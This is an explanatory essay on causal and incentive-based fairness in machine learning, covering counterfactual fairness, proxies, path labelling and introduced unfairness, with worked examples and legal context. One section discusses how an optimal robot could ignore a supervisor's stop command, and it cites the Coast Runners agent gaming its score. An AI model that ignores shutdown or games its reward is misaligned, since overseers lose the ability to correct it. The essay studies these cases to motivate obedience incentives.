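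The group averages alone show that the policy is unfair. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that a counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, meaning its predictions have the same distribution in each group. This implication holds here because nothing in the diagram causes race. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity* (2024) disputes their broader claim that the two criteria are basically equivalent.

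### What happens when we withhold the school

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the response incentive by withholding the high school from the system. In the numerical example, the system then has no useful information to distinguish applicants, so its best prediction for each is the overall pass rate of 0.62. No directed path leads from race to the prediction. The table compares this system with one that sees the school and one that sees only race.

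| System sees | Predictions | Average for group 1 / group 2 | Expected squared error | Response incentive on race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.7 or 0.5 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.2260 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.2356 | No |
| Race | 0.66 or 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.2340 | Yes |

Withholding the school raises the expected squared error by 0.0096. It removes the response incentive on race but gives race positive value of information, because a system that learned each applicant's race could reduce its error by 0.2356 − 0.2340 = 0.0016.

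This is a problem if information about race gets back into the inputs. Suppose somebody adds applicants' postcodes, and race affects where people live so strongly that the postcode reveals it perfectly. If the postcode carries no other information about grades, the system will predict 0.66 for group 1 and 0.58 for group 2. The whole gap between the groups returns, even though the postcode improves accuracy only a sixth as much as the school did. Two applicants from the same school now get different predictions if they belong to different groups, which did not happen when the system used the school as an input.

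A weaker proxy has a similar effect. If the postcode indicates the right group nine times in ten, the system's error falls by only about 0.001, but the gap between the group averages is still about 0.05. A designer who looked only at accuracy might hardly notice the difference, so it is worth checking whether each new input carries information about race before adding it to the redesigned system.

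Some proxies for race do not create a response incentive on race. Kusner and colleagues mention the race of a person's mother, which is a cause of that person's race. If the system saw the mother's race and nothing that the applicant's race affects, changing the applicant's race would not change the prediction. The system could then pass the test for race while relying on almost the same information. Kusner and colleagues conclude that the mother's race should then count as a sensitive attribute too. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it.

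Withholding every input that race affects may leave nothing to predict from. Kusner and colleagues faced this problem when predicting first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They believed that race and sex affected both of the available inputs, entrance exam scores and earlier grades, so they built two counterfactually fair predictors that used these inputs indirectly. The first estimated each student's underlying knowledge, which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. The second measured how far each student's exam score and earlier grades were above or below what a fitted model predicted from their race and sex.

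The root mean squared error was 0.929 for the first fair predictor and 0.918 for the second, about 5 or 6% higher than the 0.873 for a predictor that used everything, including race and sex. Leaving out race and sex gave an error of 0.894 but did not make the predictions fair. When Kusner and colleagues used their causal model to simulate the same students with a different race, this predictor's predictions still changed, though by less than those of the predictor that used everything. Changing a student's sex made little difference to the predictions of either of these two predictors, because sex had little effect on the scores in the fitted model. All these findings about fairness depend on the causal model being right.

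### When we want the system to respond

In other settings, a response incentive is desirable. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that should shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button. Carey calls this condition obedience.

Suppose that a warehouse robot can continue with a delivery or stop. There is a 5% chance that somebody is in its way, and a supervisor sends a stop command exactly when somebody is. The robot observes the command but cannot see the person. If its utility is 10 for continuing and 0 for stopping, the command provides no information about its utility. The link from the command to the robot's decision is therefore non-requisite, and the best policy is always to continue.

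Now suppose the designers subtract 100 if the robot hits somebody. Without the command, continuing would still be best, with an average utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5. With the command, the robot can stop in the dangerous cases and continue in the others, for an average of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Every optimal policy now stops on command, so the command has a response incentive.

The incentive disappears, however, if the robot gets a camera that reliably shows when somebody is in its way. The robot can then avoid collisions without the supervisor, so the command is again non-requisite. This would be harmless if collisions were the only reason to stop. But if the supervisor wanted to stop the robot for a reason the designers had left out of its utility, such as a chemical spill, an optimal robot would keep going.

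Such omissions are a realistic concern. Carey cites an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* by repeatedly collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race, because that scored higher. One remedy is to reward obedience directly. If the robot loses more than 10 for continuing after a stop command, every optimal policy stops on command, even if the robot has a camera. This penalty adds an arrow from the command to utility in the diagram, which makes the command requisite whatever else the robot observes.

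Even then, the graphical test does not show that the robot will obey, because a robot that speeds up when it receives a stop command is also responding to it. The designers still have to use the utilities to check that stopping is the best response.

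## Which of these tests captures unfairness?

In the accident-prediction example of Carey and colleagues, the two incentive tests give different results for race. The diagram admits a response incentive on race, because race affects a driver's address, which affects how many of their accidents are recorded. But race has no value of information, because once the system knows the address, knowing a driver's race adds no information about the records. Age could have value of information, because it affects accidents, but the predictions cannot respond to it, so there is no response incentive on age.

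Carey and colleagues suggest combining the two tests. The combined test finds an unfair incentive only if an attribute has both positive value of information and a response incentive. In this example, no attribute has both:

| Attribute | Can have value of information? | Can have a response incentive? | Unfair incentive on the combined test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | No | No |
| Marital status | No | No | No |
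| Race | No | Yes | No |

### Pricing by neighbourhood

Suppose an insurer sets premiums in proportion to these predictions. Every year, 10% of drivers have an accident, whatever their race and wherever they live. The police record 90% of accidents in the north of the city, which they patrol heavily, and 50% in the south. The best prediction is therefore 9% for a northern driver and 5% for a southern one. If 75% of the drivers in group 1 and 25% of those in group 2 live in the north, the average prediction is 8% for group 1 and 6% for group 2. Drivers in group 1 therefore pay a third more on average, although both groups have accidents at the same rate.

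Under the combined test, this insurer is not unfair, and there are arguments for that result. Two drivers on the same street pay the same premium, and the insurer would gain nothing from learning their race. Everitt and colleagues link disparate treatment to an incentive to infer the sensitive attribute, and this insurer has no such incentive. Carey and colleagues add that one might consider address a reasonable feature for predicting accident risk.

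The case against is that an address can stand in for race. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a "redlining variable" as one that the sensitive attribute affects, and that correlates with it so strongly that using either has almost the same impact. (Redlining was the American practice of denying loans and insurance to whole neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race.) In a segregated city, the address fits this description. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) finds no single clear definition of proxy discrimination, and sorts the existing ones by whether they depend on statistical dependence, causal effect or intention. An insurer who never thinks about race may still be discriminating by proxy under the definitions based on statistical dependence or causal effect, though not under those based on intention.

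Awkwardly, better data can also make the combined test stop finding an unfair incentive even as the gap between the groups grows. Suppose the insurer has only an old address, which gives the right half of the city for four drivers in five. Its best predictions are now 8.2% and 5.8%, and the averages are 7.36% for group 1 and 6.64% for group 2, a gap of 0.72 percentage points. Race has value of information, because it helps the insurer work out where a driver lives, and it still has a response incentive, so the combined test finds an unfair incentive. If the insurer obtains accurate addresses, the gap nearly triples to 2 points, but the test finds no unfair incentive.

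So the combined test would allow neighbourhood pricing that burdens one race, if the insurer knows each driver's neighbourhood precisely and race affects the records only through neighbourhood. That result is reasonable if the complaint is that the insurer is trying to infer race, but it doesn't address drivers' complaints about the premium itself.

### Labelling paths as fair or unfair

Other researchers would ask whether it is acceptable for race to affect the premium through the address. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) label variables that the sensitive attribute affects. A resolving variable is one whose dependence on the attribute we accept as non-discriminatory, such as choice of department in the Berkeley case. A proxy is one we think should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name. On what they call the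 sceptical view, every path from the attribute to the prediction is a problem unless a resolving variable blocks it. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. If nobody labels the address, a sceptic will object to the insurer and a benevolent observer will not.

Once we label a variable as a proxy, deleting it from the inputs may not be enough. Suppose the insurer also sees X, the number of accidents recorded for each driver over ten years, and that living in the north adds 0.4 to X. Let P be 1 for northern drivers and 0 for the rest, and let the prediction be aP + bX. Moving a driver to the north changes the prediction by a + 0.4b. Kilbertus and colleagues require this change to be zero, so a = −0.4b and the prediction becomes b(X − 0.4P). The insurer therefore needs the address to subtract the effect of heavier policing.

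A single variable can lie on both a fair and an unfair path. In a graph from *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), the sensitive attribute may fairly affect one input through another, but not directly. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) therefore label whole paths as fair or unfair in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. They count a decision about a person as fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Their method uses a causal model to estimate how much of each observation is due to the attribute along an unfair path, then removes that part and keeps the rest.

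Suppose a company predicts performance scores, and women score 10 points lower on average. A linear model attributes 2 points of this to a direct effect of gender and 2 points to choice of speciality. The other 6 arise because managers rate women 3 points lower, and each rating point adds 2 points to the score. If the company accepts only the effect of speciality, it adds 8 points to each woman's prediction and leaves a gap of 2. A woman with an unusually good rating still benefits from it. An earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser, which Chiappa and Gillam criticise, would average over the possible ratings and lose that information.

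The insurer's case is difficult to label because the path from race through address to premium is the same whether northern drivers have more accidents on record because of heavier policing or because of more dangerous roads. Many people would accept address as an input in the second case but not in the first. The two cases differ in why address is linked to accident records, and that link is not on the path we have to label. Value of information doesn't distinguish them either, since it is zero for race in both cases.

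Kilbertus and colleagues don't say who should attach the labels, only that "we" choose them. *SPARC* (2024), a more recent method for path-specific fairness, takes the set of unfair paths as given. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, considers the choice of sensitive attributes a value judgement that no automated procedure should make. The same reasoning seems to apply to paths. People can disagree even about whether the direct path is unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes an admissions committee that considers race directly, as affirmative action, while guarding against race affecting its decisions through culturally biased tests.

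The insurer's own statisticians are well placed to answer the factual question of why northern drivers have more accidents on record. But the insurer has a financial interest in whether that reason justifies a higher premium, so a legislature or a regulator, which also answers to the drivers, seems a better judge of that. It would need to keep the graph small, because if ten variables lie between the attribute and the decision, and each can affect all the later ones, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths to judge. Kilbertus and colleagues call judging every path tedious, and prefer to label variables for that reason.

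### What would it mean to change somebody's race?

Counterfactual fairness and response incentives both depend on what would have happened had a person's race or sex been different. Some critics doubt that this question has an answer:

1. To work out what would have happened, we have to know which change we are imagining.
2. Race and sex each combine many things, such as ancestry or chromosomes, appearance, and how other people treat a person. Different changes would alter different parts of the combination.
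3. Those changes can have different effects on the decision.
4. There is therefore no single answer to whether the decision would have been the same.

Heckerman and Shachter give an example that supports the third premise. Somebody might believe that a sex-change operation at birth would not affect a person's risk of breast cancer, but that changing the person's chromosomes at conception would. To somebody with this belief, the statement that gender causes breast cancer makes no sense on its own. According to Rosenblatt and Witter's summary, *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), by Kasirzadeh and Smart, goes further and concludes that counterfactual fairness may require an "incoherent theory" of social categories, some of which may not allow such a change at all.

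Heckerman and Shachter's own remedy is to specify the change, even if nobody could carry it out. Another is to study perceived race. Nilforoshan and colleagues point to experiments that change the name on a job application, which alters little besides what the employer believes about the applicant. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly prefer to intervene on names, visual features or the language a family speaks at home. Silva rejects the objection, arguing that aspects of race may still be causes even if no single intervention controls them all.

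Silva seems right about that, but the objection still has some force. Perceived race doesn't help in the insurer example, because the insurer never sees the drivers and sets premiums by where they live. To say that race affects a driver's address, we have to imagine something like the same person being born into a family of another race, and then decide whether the family's wealth changes too. A diagram with one node for race doesn't show which choice we made. Value of information avoids the problem because it depends only on the information race would give the system, not on what would happen if race were different.

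### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that a causal model adds little, because counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity, which we can check from each group's predictions alone.

Half of their argument is that a counterfactually fair predictor makes predictions that are independent of the sensitive attribute, because it relies on background factors that are independent of it. Silva accepts this for predictors that use only the attribute and variables it affects, if the attribute shares no hidden causes with those variables. He denies that it holds for path-specific fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of the Berkeley case without hidden common causes. In that model, unequal admission rates for men and women are enough to show counterfactual unfairness, even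 if the whole gap comes from applicants' choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam introduced path-specific fairness to avoid that conclusion.

The dispute is about whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They define a background variable equal to its output, and a second predictor that outputs this variable. The variable is independent of the protected attribute, so changing the attribute in their model doesn't change the prediction. Silva replies that they have confused a mathematical construct with a real cause.

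In his counterexample, an employer predicts performance by how many standard deviations a person's test score is above the average for their group. If scores in each group are normally distributed, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores people would get as members of one group and as members of the other. People with a prediction of 2 would have averaged 2ρ in the other group. If ρ = 1, the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, that average is only 1, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so we cannot determine ρ from any data.

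Rosenblatt and Witter say that their result applies when we have only a predictor and can build any causal model we choose. In an analysis of incentives, we cannot choose the model freely, because the diagram has to describe the environment in which the system operates. If designers could invent the causes, they could declare any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair.

### Does causal fairness leave everybody worse off?

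If an attribute has a response incentive, no optimal policy is counterfactually fair, so every fair policy gives the decision-maker less utility than an optimal one. Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that a fair policy can be worse even for decision-makers with a range of different preferences. They consider a college that sees each applicant's race and test score and has a limited number of places. The people who might run admissions all want students who will graduate, and to varying degrees they also want more students from an underrepresented group. For almost every distribution of applicants, under mild conditions, given any counterfactually fair policy there is another policy that all of them would prefer and that stays within the number of places. The same holds for path-specific fairness.

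In the college admissions example, fairness forces the college to hold a lottery. Suppose the best chance of admission is 90%, and some applicants in one group have it. Fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had as members of the other group. No chance is higher than 90%, so the average can be 90% only if every chance is 90%. If they might have had any score, everybody in the other group has a 90% chance. Applying the same rule to the remaining applicants in the first group gives them 90% too. Everyone therefore has the same chance, whatever their score, and the number of places determines what it is. In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, other policies produced both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group than the lottery did.

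One reply is to question the premise that any score is possible. If belonging to one group raises everybody's score by the same amount, the college can raise that group's admission threshold by that amount, which is fair and still rewards good scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues accept this but expect such uniform effects to be rare, because race probably affects scores in complicated ways. The lottery result also assumes that fairness must hold for each combination of race and score. Some versions of path-specific fairness require less, although the broader result typically still applies to them.

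Another reply is that the theorem is about decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. It doesn't show that each racial group does worse by that group's own preferences. Somebody who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect admission may be willing to have fewer graduates in order to avoid it. The result is useful for seeing how many graduates that person would give up, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken.

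Silva raises a related worry that counterfactual fairness may harm the people it should help. Suppose a business owner applies for a loan in a town where customers are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. A counterfactually fair lender considers how the business would have done without the prejudice. But the prejudice is real, and if the business fails, the owner is left with the debt. Silva considers this a better criticism than the technical ones. He suggests that governments or charities share the owner's risk.

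### What an incentive test inherits

The equivalence theorem links response incentives to counterfactual fairness, under which the whole effect of race on a decision counts as unfair. Someone who accepts pricing by address therefore has no reason to object to the response incentive on race in the insurance example. A path-specific response incentive would suit them better, but Carey and colleagues leave it to future work, and someone would have to label which paths are fair.

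The absence of a response incentive is easier to interpret. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from race to the decision, some optimal policy does not respond to race along any path. That policy is fair regardless of which paths people consider unfair, or how the scores a person would get as a member of different groups are correlated. The designer still has to specify which change of race the arrows represent.

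Value of information instead raises the same concerns as disparate treatment. It doesn't require saying what it would mean to change a person's race, but it does require knowing the objective, and it can be zero even when an input places a heavy burden on one group. An attribute passes the combined test whenever it passes either of the two parts, so the combined test misses any unfairness that either part misses. For example, the insurer passes even though the gap between the two groups' premiums comes entirely from where the police patrol.

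## Can a predictor be unfair when its training labels are fair?

The insurer's premiums were unequal because its labels were unequal. Labels are the known answers that a system learns to predict, which in the insurer's case were recorded accidents. But predictions can also show a wider gap between groups than the labels do, or a gap where the labels have none. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) calls this introduced unfairness and uses influence diagrams to work out when training rewards it.

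A perfectly accurate predictor could not introduce a gap between groups, since its predictions would equal the labels. An introduced gap therefore arises because the predictor's errors differ between groups.

### Introduced total variation

The total variation of a quantity is the difference between its averages in two groups. Ashurst and colleagues compare the size of this difference in the predictions and in the labels:

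introduced total variation = |gap in average prediction| − |gap in average label|

A positive figure means the predictor widened the gap, a negative figure means it narrowed the gap, and zero means it reproduced the gap. Because the formula compares only sizes, a predictor that reversed a gap without changing its size would also score zero.

The first example is a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. Its only input is the applicant's degree, which is either maths or statistics. Of the men, 80% have a maths degree and 20% a statistics degree, and the proportions are reversed for women. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, whatever their gender.

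Under squared error, the best prediction is the probability of passing, which is 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians. Under zero-one loss, which penalises every wrong answer equally, the best prediction is the more likely result, so every mathematician gets a 1 and every statistician gets a 0.

| | Average for men | Average for women | Gap | Introduced total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
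| Labels | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 | |
| Predictions under squared error | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Predictions under zero-one loss | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.588 |

The zero-one predictor is right 51% of the time. If there are equal numbers of men and women, predicting a pass for everybody would be right 50% of the time and would leave no gap. Training on zero-one loss therefore adds one percentage point of accuracy but produces a gap fifty times as large as the one in the labels.

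Separation, an older fairness criterion that also compares predictions with labels, requires that, among people with the same label, predictions do not depend on the group. If labels are 0 or 1 and predictions lie between 0 and 1, separation rules out introduced total variation, because the gap in predictions then equals the gap in labels multiplied by a number that is at most 1. That number is the average prediction for people who pass minus the average for people who fail. The converse does not hold. The squared-error predictor introduces no gap but violates separation, because women who pass are more likely than men who pass to have a statistics degree, and people with that degree get lower predictions.

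Sufficiency requires that, among people with the same prediction, labels do not depend on the group. A predictor can satisfy sufficiency and still introduce a gap. The zero-one predictor satisfies it because everyone with a prediction of 1 is a mathematician, and male and female mathematicians both pass 51% of the time. Ashurst and colleagues also prove an exact relation using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The dependence on the sensitive attribute that a predictor introduces equals the amount by which separation fails minus the amount by which sufficiency fails.

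### Which diagrams admit an introduced gap

In almost any setting, some predictor would introduce a gap, so Ashurst and colleagues consider only optimal predictors. A diagram admits an incentive for introduced total variation if, in at least one model that fits it, every optimal predictor has positive introduced total variation. They prove that, when the loss function is unrestricted, a diagram admits this incentive if and only if some requisite observation is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. The hiring diagram meets this criterion because degree is requisite and gender affects it.

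Half of the proof covers the case where no requisite observation is d-connected to the attribute. Some optimal predictor relies only on requisite observations. In this case, those observations have the same distribution in both groups, so its predictions do too. The gap in its predictions is therefore zero, which cannot be larger than the gap in the labels.

For the other half, they construct a model for every diagram that meets the criterion. One of these models can be illustrated with an exam that 60% of people in each of two groups would pass. A preliminary test reveals exactly who would pass in group 1 but gives no information about anyone in group 0. Without that information, the best prediction under zero-one loss is a pass, which is right 60% of the time. The predictor therefore passes everybody in group 0 and 60% of group 1, a gap of 0.4, although the labels have no gap. If only 40%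 of people would pass, it would instead fail everybody in group 0. The predictor can thus pass far too many or far too few people in group 0, depending on which result is more common.

This criterion is easy to meet, because many useful inputs are statistically associated with race or gender. But it shows why fair labels are not enough to make a predictor fair, since the inputs it relies on may differ between groups even if the labels do not.

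### Losses that reward the expected label

Under squared error, the exam predictor would predict 0.6 for everybody with a blank test. The average in the other group would also be 0.6, so the gap would disappear. Squared error is a P-admissible loss, which means that the best prediction is the expected label given the inputs. Cross-entropy, a standard loss for training classifiers, is also P-admissible.

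For these losses, a diagram admits the incentive only if it meets two more conditions. The sensitive attribute must not be an input, and it must be d-connected to the utility given the inputs. These are the graphical conditions for the attribute to have value of information, so the incentive requires that the predictor could do better if it had the attribute as an input.

To see why, take the average prediction in one group:

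1. Each prediction is the expected label given the inputs.
2. If the attribute is an input, or adds nothing to the inputs, each prediction is also the expected label given the inputs and the attribute.
3. Averaging those expected labels over everybody in the group gives the group's average label.

The average prediction in each group therefore equals that group's average label, so the predictor exactly reproduces the gap between the groups' average labels. In the hiring example, degree blocks every path from gender to the test result, which is why squared error gave an introduced total variation of zero.

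Ashurst and colleagues prove that a diagram that fails this stricter criterion cannot have the incentive. They do not prove that every diagram that meets it has a model with the incentive, though some diagrams do, including the one in their next example.

### The music test

A model predicts whether students will pass the test at the end of a music course. Its only input is whether they passed an initial test. Both results depend on musical aptitude, which the model does not observe, and the initial test is biased against women:

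gender → initial test ← aptitude → final test

Half the students are men and half are women, and half of each group have high aptitude. Whatever their gender, high-aptitude students pass the final test 95% of the time and low-aptitude students 5% of the time. Half the men and half the women therefore pass, so the labels are balanced. But all the high-aptitude men pass the initial test, while only 90% of the high-aptitude women do. Low-aptitude men and women both pass it 5% of the time.

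Half of all students pass the initial test, and 95% of those who do have high aptitude. Their chance of passing the final test is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Among those who fail the initial test, 5% have high aptitude, and their chance of passing the final test is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. These are the best predictions under squared error. Since 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women pass the initial test, the average prediction is about 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women. The labels have no gap between men and women, so the predictor has introduced one of about 0.04. Under zero-one loss, the gap is 0.05.

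In the diagram, the initial test is a collider, and observing it opens the path from gender to the final test. A woman who fails the initial test is more likely to be a talented student than a man who fails it. The predictor cannot account for this difference because gender is not one of its inputs.

Suppose the developer now adds gender to the inputs. The best predictions become:

| Initial test | Gender withheld | Women, gender given | Men, gender given |
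|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.050 |

The average is now exactly 0.5 for both groups, and the introduced gap is gone. (Ashurst and colleagues print 0.01 for a man who fails the initial test, which appears to be a slip. No high-aptitude man fails it, so such a man must have low aptitude, and low-aptitude students pass the final test 5% of the time. With 0.01, the two averages would not match.)

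The same remedy works for any diagram. Ashurst and colleagues show that if the sensitive attribute is an input and the loss is P-admissible, no model gives an incentive for introduced total variation, however complicated the relationships between its variables. Kusner and colleagues' insurer, which could subtract the effect of race from a driver's taste for red cars, was a linear case of this.

That is an argument against "fairness through unawareness", the policy of deleting the sensitive attribute in the hope of making predictions fair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the familiar objection that this fails because the remaining inputs contain proxies for the attribute. The problem is worse in the music test, where the deletion itself causes the gap. The predictor needs a student's gender as an input to correct for a test that treats men and women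 differently.

### What the individual student gets

The remedy equalises group averages, but it lowers the prediction for women who pass the initial test from 0.905 to 0.903. Passing is slightly weaker evidence of aptitude for women because talented women sometimes fail, which leaves a slightly higher share of lucky low-aptitude students among those who pass. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that the drop may seem unfair to the high-aptitude women who pass, even though the women who fail gain much more.

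Splitting the students by aptitude makes the result look less satisfactory still. The stated probabilities give these average predictions:

| | Women / men, gender withheld | Women / men, gender given |
|---|---|---|
| High aptitude | 0.824 / 0.905 | 0.826 / 0.907 |
| Low aptitude | 0.136 / 0.136 | 0.174 / 0.093 |
| All students | 0.480 / 0.520 | 0.500 / 0.500 |

High-aptitude women receive predictions 0.081 lower than high-aptitude men, whether or not the predictor uses gender. Using gender makes the average predictions for women and men equal by raising predictions for low-aptitude women and lowering them for low-aptitude men. Some of the women who failed the initial test have high aptitude, but the predictor cannot identify them, so it raises the prediction for all the women who failed. Giving high-aptitude women the same predictions as high-aptitude men would require a better initial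 test or a second source of evidence about aptitude.

So I would not call the corrected predictor fair just because its introduced total variation is zero. But the case for withholding gender is weaker, because withholding it does not help the talented women and puts women at a disadvantage on average.

### Effects along a particular path

Group averages can also hide an introduced effect. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, a company trains a model to imitate human reviewers' résumé scores. The model sees only the applicant's degree, again maths or statistics. The reviewers value the two degrees equally and start from a score of 5 for both, but they unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 point for women. There are equal numbers of men and women, 80% of the mathematicians are men, and 80% of the statisticians are women.

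Under squared error, the best prediction for a mathematician is 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6, and for a statistician it is 4.4. The model gives statisticians a lower prediction because most of them are women, although no reviewer thinks less of a statistics degree.

Total variation does not reveal this. The reviewers' scores average 6 for men and 4 for women, a gap of 2. The model's scores average 5.36 and 4.64, a gap of 0.72. Introduced total variation is therefore 0.72 − 2 = −1.28, which looks like an improvement.

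Ashurst and colleagues therefore apply the same subtraction to path-specific effects:

path-specific introduced effect = |effect along the chosen paths on the prediction| − |effect along the chosen paths on the label|

If the men had the degrees they would have had as women, the share of mathematicians among them would fall from 80% to 20%, and their average prediction would fall by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. The reviewers' scores would not change, because they value both degrees equally. The introduced effect along the paths from gender through degree is therefore 0.72 − 0 = 0.72.

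This bears on the dispute over labelling paths as fair or unfair. Most of us accept degree as a criterion because of what it shows about an applicant's suitability, but in this model it has an effect only because it indicates gender. Somebody who considers degree a reasonable criterion would still label the path through it as fair and might approve the model. Kilbertus and colleagues did not explain how to recognise a proxy, but an introduced effect through a variable is some evidence that the variable is a proxy.

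The problem can arise even without biased reviewers. If they instead gave the extra points for coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among the men, one could regard the labels as fair, but the model would still mark down statistics in the same way.

It also creates a risk for methods that remove an unfair effect and keep the fair ones. If a developer blocks the direct effect of gender on the prediction, training can shift part of that effect onto degree, where nobody is checking for it.

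The graphical test for this incentive resembles the test for a response incentive. A diagram admits the incentive if and only if one of the chosen paths runs from the attribute to the prediction through a requisite observation. Data on predictions, labels and groups are enough to measure total variation, but measuring the effect usually requires the causal graph, and sometimes the exact functions.

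The résumé example also shows when adding the sensitive attribute is a bad idea. A model given gender would predict 6 for every man and 4 for every woman. The introduced effect through degree would disappear, but the gap between the groups would grow from 0.72 to the full 2 points of the reviewers' bias. Adding the attribute makes predictions only as fair as the labels, so a developer has to judge first whether the labels are fair. For the insurer that relies on police records, the introduced total variation would be zero because the labels already contain the whole effect of the patrols.

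### How often does it happen?

A diagram that admits an incentive does not always produce one, so Ashurst and colleagues ran a simulation to measure how often it does. They used PyCID, an open-source program for working with influence diagrams, to generate random six-node diagrams with random probabilities at each node. They drew 1,000 models that met the general criterion and 1,000 that met the stricter one.

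Introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the first set, which used zero-one loss, and in 16% of the second, which used a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of nodes or arrows made little difference.

They describe this as a large proportion of the time. It is too large to dismiss the incentive as purely theoretical, but in at least four out of five models that met a criterion, the optimal predictor introduced a gap of at most 0.01. The models' probabilities were also random, which makes them a poor guide to any particular admissions office or lender.

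### Turning a score into a decision

The guarantee for P-admissible losses covers scores, but many organisations need a yes or a no. If they accept everyone whose score is at least 0.5, they get the same predictions as with zero-one loss. In the music example, giving the model gender as an input then no longer helps, because 0.903 and 0.907 both become a yes, 0.136 and 0.05 both become a no, and the gap is 0.05 as before.

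Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give a starker case in *Mind the Gap*, in which gender is the only input. Human recruiters hired 49% of women and 51% of men. A model trained on their decisions gives each woman a score of 0.49 and each man a score of 0.51, which reproduces the gap of 2 percentage points. If the company hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it hires every man and no women.

The margin complement is a person's decision minus their score. It is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman and 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man. These values differ by 0.98, so the threshold contributes 98 points of the 100-point gap. Under the method's causal assumptions, an analyst can divide the gap in decisions, for each type of path from the attribute, into the part inherited from the real outcomes and the part due to the threshold.

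They applied this to data from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a commercial score to predict reoffending. Race had no statistically significant direct effect on reoffending, but it did have one on the score. Ashurst and colleagues would call this an introduced effect along the direct path. Applying a 50% threshold had a pronounced further effect along every type of path. These findings depend on the assumption that no hidden common causes distort the comparison, which is hard to check for something like reoffending.

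American law lets an employer use some criteria that disadvantage a group if the business needs them. Plecko and Bareinboim use their analysis to distinguish two versions of this rule. Under weak business necessity, the employer could pass on a difference between groups that exists in the real outcomes, but could not enlarge it by applying a threshold. Under strong business necessity, it could also enlarge the difference this way. They suggest that regulators specify which version they mean.

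Ashurst and colleagues mention another solution, which is to accept each person with a probability equal to their score. This preserves the guarantee but reduces accuracy. In the music example with gender as an input, a threshold gives the right answer for 90.5% of students, while random acceptance gives it for about 83%. Two students with identical records could also get different answers by chance. These problems do not arise if the output is naturally a quantity, such as the sum that an insurer pays to a customer.

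### Is it legal to use the attribute?

A developer who adds race or gender to the inputs may violate discrimination law. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) states that disparate treatment in the United States can include algorithms that explicitly use a protected attribute, or a proxy for it, to treat groups differently. On the anti-classification view of the law, any differential treatment based on such an attribute is discriminatory. The corrected music predictor would then be unlawful, because it scores a woman who failed the initial test above a man who failed it.

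*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) is more optimistic, citing the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's argument that using race to decide which other factors belong in an algorithm is not necessarily disparate treatment. This seems to help a developer who wants to find out whether the initial test is biased and then replace it. It is less clear whether the argument also protects a model that gives different scores to a man and a woman with the same test result. The answer may also depend on the attribute, because American courts apply different levels of scrutiny to race, gender and sexual orientation, as *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) points out.

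*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) notes that disparate treatment in the United States requires an intention to discriminate, whereas the European Union's rule against direct discrimination depends on the grounds for a decision. A developer who adds gender to remove a gap has a good argument that they did not intend to discriminate, but gender would still be among the grounds for the decision.

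Recent American credit policy makes withholding the attribute look safer for lenders. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact, meaning harm to one group from a practice that is neutral on its face. A lender whose model introduces a gap because it lacks the applicant's race therefore faces less legal risk under this rule than before. The rule also prohibits or restricts targeting special credit programmes by characteristics such as race or sex, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. It took effect on 21 July 2026, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that the courts may not agree with the Bureau's reading of the Act.

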